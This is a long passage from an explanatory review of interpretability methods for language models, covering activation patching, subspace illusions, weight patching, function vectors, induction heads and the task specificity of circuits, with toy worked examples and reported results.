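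Hase and colleagues think that causal tracing finds where the model's activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where a change to the weights can best alter what the model says. On this view, the results don't show that tracing identifies the wrong place. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so, which would explain why edits succeed in so many places. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers. The results do undermine the use of a successful edit as evidence that the fact was already stored in the edited layer.

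Manipulating a site can produce a behaviour that the site does not produce in normal operation. If an engineer cut into a radio's speaker cable and connected a recording of the news, the listener would hear the news whatever the position of the dial, but this would not show that the cable normally determines the station. Editing the weights of an MLP block can even make it drive an answer it previously had no influence on.

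### How a patch can create a pathway

Activation patching seems safer than editing in this respect, because the patched values come from ordinary inputs. That protection is weaker if a researcher patches only part of a component's activation. Researchers do this because a component may represent several things at once, each as a direction in the space of its activations. Patching along one direction transfers a single property, such as which name came first, and leaves the rest as it was. If **p** is the activation on the prompt that supplies the value, **q** is the activation on the prompt that receives it and **v** is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

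**q** + ((**p** − **q**)·**v**)**v**

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method for finding a suitable direction. DAS starts from some direction and adjusts it by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the direction found by subspace activation patching may have no role in the model's normal operation. It can be a mixture of two directions, one that varies with the input but does not affect the output, and one that could affect the output but does not normally vary.

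A component with only two numbers is enough to show the effect. Suppose its state is (2, 0) on "The capital of France is" and (−2, 0) on "The capital of Italy is". The first number depends on the country, but nothing uses it. The second number is always 0, but later layers would respond to it if it changed. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is

logit difference = *R* + 2 × (second number)

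where *R*, the contribution of the rest of the network, is 2 for France and −2 for Italy. The component contributes nothing in either case. Now patch from the French prompt into the Italian one along the diagonal direction **v** = (1/√2, 1/√2):

1. The difference between the two states is (2, 0) − (−2, 0) = (4, 0).
2. Its projection on the diagonal is 4/√2, or about 2.83.
3. Multiplying this by **v** gives (2, 2), the amount to add.
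4. The patched state is (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2).

The second number is now 2, so the component adds 4 to the logit difference and the model answers "Paris".

| What is patched into the Italian prompt | Component's state | Logit difference | Patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number only | (2, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| Second number only | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| Whole component | (2, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |

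The diagonal direction is a perfect driver according to its patch score, but the model could do without the component that contains it. Zeroing the whole component would not change the output on either prompt. The patch uses the variation in the first number to change the second number, which never changes by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for the position signal in an MLP block between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, although the original study had found that this block contributes little. The next table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

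| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream after this block |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its inactive part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The "inactive part" is the part of the direction with no effect on the output. For the residual stream, the researchers counted a part as inactive if the name movers' queries did not depend on it. In the MLP block, the effect mostly disappeared when they removed this part, and patching the entire activation slightly strengthened the original preference. In the residual stream, the effect persisted in both tests.

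An MLP block has many dimensions available for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, its 3,072 hidden activations feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect than before. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't depend on anything the block has learned, so it is poor evidence of what the block does.

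Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching along a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain the findings of Hase and colleagues. Patching along a direction adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the MLP block's output, as ROME does when it adds (**b**·**x**)**a**. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by changing the activation along one direction. Without the inactive part of that direction, the rewrite score dropped below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a pathway that the model did not use, whether or not the layer stored the fact. Meng and colleagues' edits generalised best at layer 18, slightly before layers 20 to 35, so the explanation may not cover their best edits.

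### Whether the result is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such a direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object to the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main objection is that the test for illusions also flags directions that everyone accepts.

Their example is a small network from the original paper. It takes a number *x*, computes the hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is *x* again. The third value carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but so does patching along an equal mixture of the first two values. The test is supposed to distinguish the two cases by removing the part of each direction that has no effect on the output.

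But the genuine direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a part with no effect. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the first of these doesn't change the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the second changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, or 20% of the way to 5, so this test would classify the genuine direction as an illusion.

The 20% figure depends on how the direction is scaled. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula applies to vectors of length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling the vector would strengthen their argument, but the rescaled patch gives the full 5, so the genuine direction passes the test. The mixture also passes, because the two directions are identical after the removal and rescaling. The test therefore fails to distinguish them in this network under either scaling, which supports the broader criticism.

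Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. In the MLP block of GPT-2 small, patching made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. They point out that a logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of one of two names from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model still prefers that name. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three of this strength would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each factual direction was fitted to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model repeat one particular answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

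The two groups largely agree about GPT-2 small itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search with DAS, they also found almost no information in the MLP blocks about the names' positions. Patching the residual stream produced the expected answer about 70% of the time, and the signal came mainly from attention in the layer that contains some of the S-inhibition heads.

Makelov and colleagues still disagree with Wu and colleagues about how to describe a direction such as the diagonal in the two-number component. That component has a second diagonal, (1/√2, −1/√2). On the French prompt, the first diagonal contributes 2 to the logit difference and the second contributes −2. On the Italian prompt, the signs are reversed. One could therefore say that both diagonals carry information about the country and that their effects always cancel. Wu and colleagues consider such findings genuine facts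 about how a network represents information. Makelov and colleagues accept that the mathematics allows this description but doubt that models contain many strong signals that cancel exactly. They argue that almost every MLP block between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair, even though most blocks seem to matter little for any one task.

This question does not need to be settled to tell drivers from enablers. The MLP block's ordinary states on the two prompts lead to nearly the same result, so the block as a whole does not determine the answer in normal operation. A researcher who finds a promising direction should therefore also patch the whole component. If the direction has a strong effect and the component has none, the direction may not drive the behaviour in normal operation. Agreement between the two results is not conclusive either, because redundancy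 can hide a component's contribution.

### Activations outside their normal range

The diagonal patch left the component in the state (0, 2), which neither prompt produces. It therefore fails the condition, adapted from Weber, that some ordinary input should produce the new activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that many kinds of intervention often put a network into states it would not normally reach. The paper calls this divergence *harmless* or *pernicious* depending on how the rest of the network responds. Pernicious divergence can activate a hidden pathway that still produces the expected answer.

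The size of the divergence is a poor guide to its kind. In the two-number component, changing the first number from −2 to 10 takes the state far outside its normal range but has no effect, while changing the second number by only 2 reverses the answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. They added artificial pathways that stay inactive on all the test prompts but can switch on when an intervention produces an unusual state. These pathways left the models' normal behaviour unchanged. Switching them off again showed which successful interventions depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that".

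The obvious way to check whether a patch succeeded through an artificial pathway is to measure how far the patched activation lies from the nearest ordinary one. Liu and Chen scored such checks by how often a success through an artificial pathway was ranked as more suspicious than a success through the normal mechanism, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, the distance check scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that successes through the artificial pathway tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than successes through the normal mechanism did.

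Checking neurons later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron's activity in ordinary runs that gave the same answer, then repeated the intervention while keeping each neuron within its range. If much of the model's preference disappeared, the preference had depended on abnormal activity. This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the artificial pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. These scores are an upper bound, because the check removes exactly that kind of activity. When every neuron stayed within its own range and only their combination was abnormal, the scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. More elaborate versions sometimes helped, but not reliably.

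The experiments also bear on the dispute about DAS. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. Evidently, a method that searches for any direction with the desired effect does not favour the mechanism the model normally uses.

It is less clear how often ordinary models contain such pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal neurons in this way. In an unmodified Qwen model, the proportion was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement, but only when the researchers barred DAS from using the direction that normally carries the information. The low figures may understate the problem, because the check can miss abnormal combinations of normal values.

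### Where a capability originates

A component that takes part in normal operation may still only pass on what earlier components have computed. Patching its activation then restores the behaviour, although its own weights may contain little of the relevant knowledge. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish such components from those where a capability originates.

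One method compares two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version that further training made better at following instructions. Researchers keep the input the same, copy the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the second model into the base model, and measure how much of the difference between the models this removes.

Because following an instruction affects a whole answer and not just one word, they measure an internal state instead of the output. They run the trained model on prompts with and without an instruction and average the difference between its activations at a chosen layer and token. This gives a direction associated with following instructions. If *F* measures how closely a model's activation matches this direction, the score of a component is

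score = (*F* after copying the weights − *F* of the base model) / (*F* of the trained model − *F* of the base model)

averaged over inputs. Testing every neuron exactly would take too long, so the researchers use gradients to estimate which ones are worth testing. They also calculate a second score by copying a component's activation from the trained model instead of its weights.

An invented chain of two components shows how the two scores can differ. A sender multiplies its input by a weight, and a relay passes the result on. Training changes the sender's weight from 0 to 1 but leaves the relay's weight at 1. Copying the relay's activation scores 1, fully restoring the signal, because the activation contains what the sender contributed. Copying the relay's weight has no effect because training didn't change it. The sender scores 1 on both measures.

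Sun, Zhang and colleagues use this approach to describe a sequence in which components in early layers are the likely sources of the capability, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route the signal, and later components turn it into an answer. They also used the scores to decide how to combine the weights of several specialised models, and report better average performance than with the other methods they tried. That is useful in practice, but as Hase and colleagues found, a good place to change a model is not necessarily where a behaviour comes from.

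"Source" also has a narrow meaning here. The score reflects only what training changed between the two models, so a component whose weights stayed the same scores 0, even if the capability depends on it in both models. Weight Patching therefore misses some enablers for the same reason that activation patching misses the gate in the toy network. It can also miss changes that work only together, as denoising can in an AND gate. This would happen if training had also changed the relay's weight from 0 to 1.

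Weight Patching could be applied to facts, but what it could find would depend on which models were compared. A model before and after a ROME edit would be a suitable pair. The method would correctly trace the new answer to the edited block, since the two models differ nowhere else, but this would not show where the original model had stored the old answer.

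## Attention heads tested for transfer between prompts

If an attention head's output determines which calculation a model performs, moving that output into another prompt should change the calculation. Quirke (*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, 2026) tested this in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, identifying properties of numbers (such as whether they are odd or even), and answering questions about dates and clock times.

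The answer to "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" is 2:00. If a head determines whether the model adds or subtracts, replacing its activation with the one from "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" should push the model towards 8:00. A head that only keeps the question in a usable form would not have this effect, even if removing it badly harms the model's performance.

### Four questions about a head

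Quirke separates four questions that researchers often treat as one:

1. *Is the head necessary?* Set its output to zero at every token and measure how much less likely the right answer becomes. The loss should be larger on one task than on any other.
2. *Is task information readable from it?* Train a simple classifier to identify the task from the head's activation.
3. *Does restoring it repair the damage?* Zero the head, then put its original activation back, either at the tokens of the prompt or at those of the answer.
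4. *Does its activation carry the computation into another prompt?* Move the activation from a source prompt into a target prompt that requires a different calculation.

An enabler can pass the tests of necessity, readability and repair. For example, a gate might be open for every question about clock times and closed for everything else. Closing it would damage answers about times, a classifier could use it to recognise such questions, and reopening it would repair the damage. But the gate is open for both "before" and "after" questions, so copying its state from one to the other would not change the answer.

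A positive result in the transfer test can also mislead, because a patch moves everything the activation contains, including information about the numbers and the wording. Quirke therefore compared each patch with several controls:

- In the *same-computation control*, the source is another subtraction question. If it raises the score of the source answer as much as an addition question does, the rise can't be due to addition.
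- In the *same-answer control*, the source requires a different calculation but has the same answer as the target. "What time is it 1 hour after 1:00?" would do here, since the answer is also 2:00. A similar effect in this control suggests that the patch moves the answer, or the general context, and not the operation.
- In the *random control*, the patch is a random change of the same size, which shows how much any disturbance would affect the answer.

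Patching the target with its own activation should have no effect. Quirke also required the patch to change the model's top-ranked answer, because a small shift in probability does not mean the model has switched operations.

### Clock times in Qwen

The heads that Qwen needs for clock times looked promising. Zeroing the top five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), making it about 6.5 times less likely. The largest loss on any other task was 0.486 nats, a factor of about 1.6.

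The leading head is the first head in the first layer. Restoring its activation in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%. The model therefore relies on this head while it processes the question.

Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question. This raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. The increase is not good evidence that the patch transferred addition, because the same-computation control raised the log-probability by 1.338 nats, even though its source prompt involved no addition. Other times associated with the source also became more likely, as did impossible times. The result was similar for all five heads together: the patch raised the log-probability by 1.328 nats and the control raised it by 1.600.

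The head therefore seems to carry broad context from the source prompt. This is plausible because the head is in the first layer, where it receives only the vectors for individual tokens. Its output mixes information about the words and numbers in the prompt, which may include the word "after" but will also include much else.

Using the logit difference would not have avoided the problem. The patch raised the source answer by 1.489 nats relative to the right answer, which would again have looked like success. Imported context can produce such a shift for reasons unrelated to the operation.

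This head's state affects the scores of the answers, so the head isn't a pure enabler like the gate in the toy network. But the experiment undermines the narrower claim that the head's state selects addition or subtraction.

### Heads that repair an ablation but do not transfer

The other heads that Quirke examined individually and found to act mainly at the prompt gave these results:

| Model and task | Layer and head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
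|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, properties of numbers | 0, 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 8, 11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 6, 4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 8, 1 | 95% | +0.126 |

None of the tested attention heads transferred the computation. In the last row, the source answer gained 0.236 nats relative to the right answer, but it gained more, 0.279 nats, in a control that used the same comparison.

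The head for dates in Mistral comes closest to a typical enabler. A classifier could identify the prompt's task from the head's activation 93% of the time, but could tell "before" from "after" only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. If the head's state is nearly the same for both questions, a patch has little to transfer. Classifier accuracy is weak evidence of a head's role, though, because randomly chosen heads from the same layers revealed the task at least as well as the selected ones.

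Quirke chose the heads by zero ablation, so the sample may well contain many enablers, and that may also explain some of the failures.

### Function vectors

Some states do carry a task into a new prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for them in *in-context learning*, where a model works out a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", for instance, it should answer "dirty". They extracted a *function vector* for each task as follows:

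1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of the task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer define a task. Run the model on these prompts and replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.
3. Select the heads with the highest scores across all tasks. In GPT-J they used 10 of 448.
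4. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.

The test adds the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer after ten proper examples.

| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with function vector | Llama 2 (70B) | Llama 2 (70B) with function vector |
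|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in prompts with a different layout. Across 20 other templates without examples, they raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results varied widely. In ordinary text such as "When I think of *x*, I usually", GPT-J produced the opposite of *x* 61.1% of the time with the vector for opposites, compared with 0% without it.

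These heads are good candidates for drivers because their state determines which specific task GPT-J performs. The same ten heads make it give an opposite, a capital city or a French translation. The vector sets only the task, so the answer still depends on the input word.

Two differences in method help explain why function vectors transferred when the heads in Qwen did not. Todd and colleagues chose heads by a form of denoising, which favours components whose activations can supply the task, whereas Quirke chose them by how much damage removing them caused. Function vectors are also averaged over many prompts, which removes most of the detail of any single prompt, while the patch in Qwen carried over the source prompt's details.

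### Supplying a task and overriding one

The test of function vectors was also easier. A prompt without examples, or with shuffled ones, does not specify a task, so the vector only has to supply one, whereas the patch in the question about clock times had to override the word "before".

Quirke tested how much the prompt mattered by extracting a function vector for a comparison task in Qwen. The vector raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% in prompts that left the task open. When the prompt explicitly required the opposite comparison, the success rate was 0% with or without the vector. A state that can determine the task in one setting may fail to do so in another, so the failed patches in Qwen, Llama and Mistral don't prove that the heads carry no operation.

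A second check used a tiny transformer that Quirke trained to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact internal state for the operation. Changing this state overrode the requested operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the most effective random change. The other two runs produced no such state, so they could not test the method. Neither check shows that patching a single head in a large model would reveal an operation if the head carried one.

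The study's full set of transfer tests covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task and fixed templates. The results for individual heads have no confidence intervals, and they do not rule out that MLP blocks, or several heads together, carry the operation.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report a more successful attempt to override a task, in Llama3-70B. Their prompts follow one of two rules. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Here is a shortened version with invented words:

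| Prompt | Complete example | Incomplete example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (ABA) | dog cup dog | sun map | sun |
| Source (ABB) | cup dog dog | map sun | sun |

As a control, both prompts have the same answer, "sun", so a patch that carried this answer from the source to the target would leave the target's answer unchanged. A patch that carried the rule ABB would change the target's answer to "map", which is not the right answer to either prompt.

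Yang and colleagues found heads in the middle layers whose activations shifted the model towards the new answer in this test. A second test, which kept the rule the same and exchanged the words, identified other heads, in later layers, that carry the word itself. Their score measures a change in the logit difference, so it doesn't show how often the model switched answers. The results still show that a patch can be designed to separate a rule from the answer it produces.

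### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Before function-vector heads were proposed, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Copying alone can't produce "dirty" in the example above, because the word isn't in the prompt.

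In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They scored every head for induction, using random sequences repeated twice, and for its contribution to function vectors, then took the top 2% on each measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But function-vector heads typically scored higher for induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads typically scored similarly high for their contribution to function vectors.

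This correlation can make an ablation misleading, because some of the ablated induction heads may also be function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they excluded heads that were also function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with over a billion weights reduced accuracy little more than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy a lot when they excluded the induction heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

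Because this was mean ablation, the drop in accuracy suggests that function-vector heads carry information the model uses to perform the task. The comparison is reasonably fair, because Yin and Steinhardt identified these heads on one set of tasks and measured accuracy on another.

But the result depends on the effect being explained. The earlier work on induction heads measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, ablating induction heads affected this measure more than ablating function-vector heads. Induction heads help a model use a long text, even if they contribute little to performing a task from examples.

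### Whether induction heads enable function-vector heads to form

Induction heads might still enable in-context learning by helping function-vector heads form during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven models at eight stages of training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

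Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the function-vector mechanism develops. The order of events does not establish this, and some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. They did not test the conjecture but suggested doing so by removing induction heads during training.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to this experiment. They trained a model with a billion weights but ignored its errors wherever copying would have given the right token. If "New York" appears twice, for example, the prediction of the second "York" after "New" doesn't count towards training. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal.

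| | Ordinary training | Copying not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random sequences, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever had a very high induction score | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Final accuracy on 34 in-context tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example contains the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The 34 tasks generally require an answer that the model can't copy, although the answer sometimes appears among the examples by chance. In the last row, which excludes such cases, the model without rewards for copying did better. Şahin and colleagues also trained a model while ignoring the same number of tokens at random, and it repeated sequences almost as well as the ordinary model (93.5%). Having fewer tokens to learn from therefore doesn't explain the loss of copying.

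Function-vector heads still developed and mattered for the tasks, so the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads is not necessary for them to form. The training method reduced induction without eliminating it, so weaker induction might still be necessary. The main comparison uses only one training run for each method, though two further runs with different random seeds showed similar trends.

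### Instructions and worked examples

Function vectors come from prompts with examples, but users often just describe what they want. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from short instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Their comparison prompts, which did not specify the task, were random tokens, ordinary text and instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the vectors from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

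However, the top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions shared only 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. That is still far more overlap than chance would produce, because two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would usually share none.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and taking their activations from the other. These worked less well than ordinary function vectors. In most cases, mixed vectors worked better when the heads were chosen with instructions and the activations came from examples than the other way round. The researchers infer that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

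Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone, which might mean they contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

The causal role of these heads is therefore only partly stable. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, the claim "these heads determine the task when the prompt gives examples" gives more guidance than the same claim without the condition. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed, and that they tested only simple tasks in models of up to 8 billion weights.

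### Heads whose state stays the same across formats

A head can also represent a task the same way in every format without having much effect on the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied this in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions involving another language, and multiple-choice questions.

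They ranked the heads by causal effect and by invariance. They measured causal effect with the denoising score of Todd and colleagues, averaged over all formats. They measured invariance by comparing a head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head ranks highly on invariance if its outputs are similar whenever two prompts involve the same relation, whatever their format. The top 20 heads on the two lists had no overlap in Llama 3.1 70B and at most four heads in common in the other models.

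Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the most invariant heads to get a *concept vector*. To compare it with the function vector, they prompted Llama 3.1 70B with a mix of examples of opposites and translations into French. After "salty", the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added a vector for opposites. The table shows which tokens gained most, in percentage points.

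| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions involving French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions in English | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the bracket begins an answer to a multiple-choice question. The function vector evidently carries the format as well as the relation. Vectors for the same relation were nearly identical within a format but almost unrelated between open and multiple-choice questions.

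When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from open questions into multiple-choice ones, they identified the same function-vector heads as before. The causal role of these heads is fairly stable across question formats, but the state that triggers a given task differs between them. The earlier success with 20 templates is consistent with this, since those templates differed only in details such as labels and punctuation.

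The role of the concept heads is less clear. Their state varies with the relation and hardly depends on the format, as one might expect if they drove the model's behaviour, but patching them has little effect. Concept vectors also do almost nothing when the prompt contains no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that is already present.

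Even this limited influence may not reflect what the concept heads normally do. The researchers added the vectors at whatever strength worked best, and as with the subspace illusion, an artificial change can have effects that a component doesn't have in ordinary use. They suggest that concept heads may recognise a relation that function-vector heads then apply, or may be a backup circuit. Patching the concept heads after ablating the function-vector heads could help to distinguish these possibilities, because a backup should have a larger effect without them.

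## Circuits compared across six tasks

A component that matters for several tasks may supply different information for each one, or it may provide something that all of them need. We can't tell which from an experiment on one task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore looked for the circuits behind six tasks in each of five language models. They then checked whether removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does. This tests whether circuits are specific to their tasks, not whether a component's state determines the answer.

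| Task | What the model has to do | How the researchers corrupt the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of two digits | Use a different sum |
| Boolean logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | Change one word so that the answer flips |
| Indirect object | Name the person who receives the gift | Swap the two names |
| Copying colours | Pick the colour of an object mentioned in a passage | Reorder the answer options |
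| ARC Easy and ARC Challenge (two tasks) | Answer multiple-choice science questions | Reorder the answer options |

The five models have between 2.6 and 4 billion weights. Two are versions of Gemma 2, two are versions of Llama 3.2, and one is Qwen3-4B.

### From prompts to circuits

Patching each component separately on thousands of prompts would take too long, so Li and Subramani estimated the effects. Their main method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), gives each component the score

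score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · average gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of the right answer changes as the activation changes. EAP-IG averages it over five points between the corrupted and the clean input. A second method, relevance patching (RelP), uses the same product but calculates the gradient differently. With either method, a component that has the same activation on both prompts scores exactly 0, so a perfectly constant enabler like the gate in the toy network can't be part of a circuit.

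The circuit for a single prompt is the 10% of components with the highest scores. The circuit for a task consists of the components that appear in at least half of its 1,000 single-prompt circuits. Li and Subramani built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which number between 234 and 1,188 per model, and another from individual MLP neurons, which number at least 229,376 per model.

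### Reuse, necessity and the specificity gap

The first measure is how much of a typical prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. If Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt *i*, and S is the set of components that appear in at least a proportion *P* of these circuits, then

Reuse@*P* = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where the vertical bars count components. Suppose the circuits for three prompts are {a, b}, {a, b} and {a, c}. With *P* at 50%, the task's circuit is {a, b}. It covers all of the first two circuits and half of the third, so Reuse@50% is 83%.

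The second measure compares zero ablation of the task's circuit with zero ablation of a random control set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, chosen from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If normal accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 80% without the control set and to 35% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

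For the third measure, let Δ(A, B) be the number of percentage points that task A loses when the researchers remove the circuit of task B. Then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the five other tasks

A gap of 0 means that other tasks' circuits are as important to task A as its own circuit. Li and Subramani used 200 further prompts per task to measure all accuracies after ablation.

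| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50% | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur across prompts but are hardly specific to their task. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but few of the neurons that matter for one prompt matter for most others.

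### How much depends on the size of the units

The low specificity of the larger units is partly due to how the researchers ranked them. An MLP block is much bigger than an attention head, so it tends to score higher. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a single-prompt circuit is limited to 24 components. On addition, an average of 23.7 of those 24 are MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22, however different the tasks are.

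In the Llama and Qwen models, heads make up more than half of most circuits, and the circuits for different tasks overlap less than in Gemma. The specificity gaps in these models under EAP-IG are still only between −0.6 and 2.7 points, so the crowding in Gemma doesn't explain the whole result.

The size of these circuits causes another problem. Llama-3.2-3B's circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and a model without any MLP blocks can probably do very little. If two ablations both reduce accuracy to its minimum, the gap is 0 whatever the components do. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the circuit for addition did turn out to be specific in most models. The necessity scores also need some caution, because a control set drawn from outside this Llama circuit can't contain any MLP blocks.

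The two attribution methods also disagree about which components belong in a circuit. Their scores for the same prompt have an average rank correlation of only 0.36. To compare circuits, Li and Subramani divided the number of components two circuits share by the number in either. By this measure, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap by 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56. The direction of patching may explain part of the disagreement. RelP takes its gradient on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to denoising, whereas EAP-IG averages gradients over points between the clean and corrupted prompts. But the contrast between neurons and larger units appears with both methods, so it is more trustworthy than any particular list of components.

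### What all six circuits share

Li and Subramani tested whether the components that a circuit doesn't share with another task's circuit are the ones specific to its task. They split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task, using only components that appeared in all 1,000 single-prompt circuits. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the exclusive components usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task they came from. However, addition's exclusive components accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

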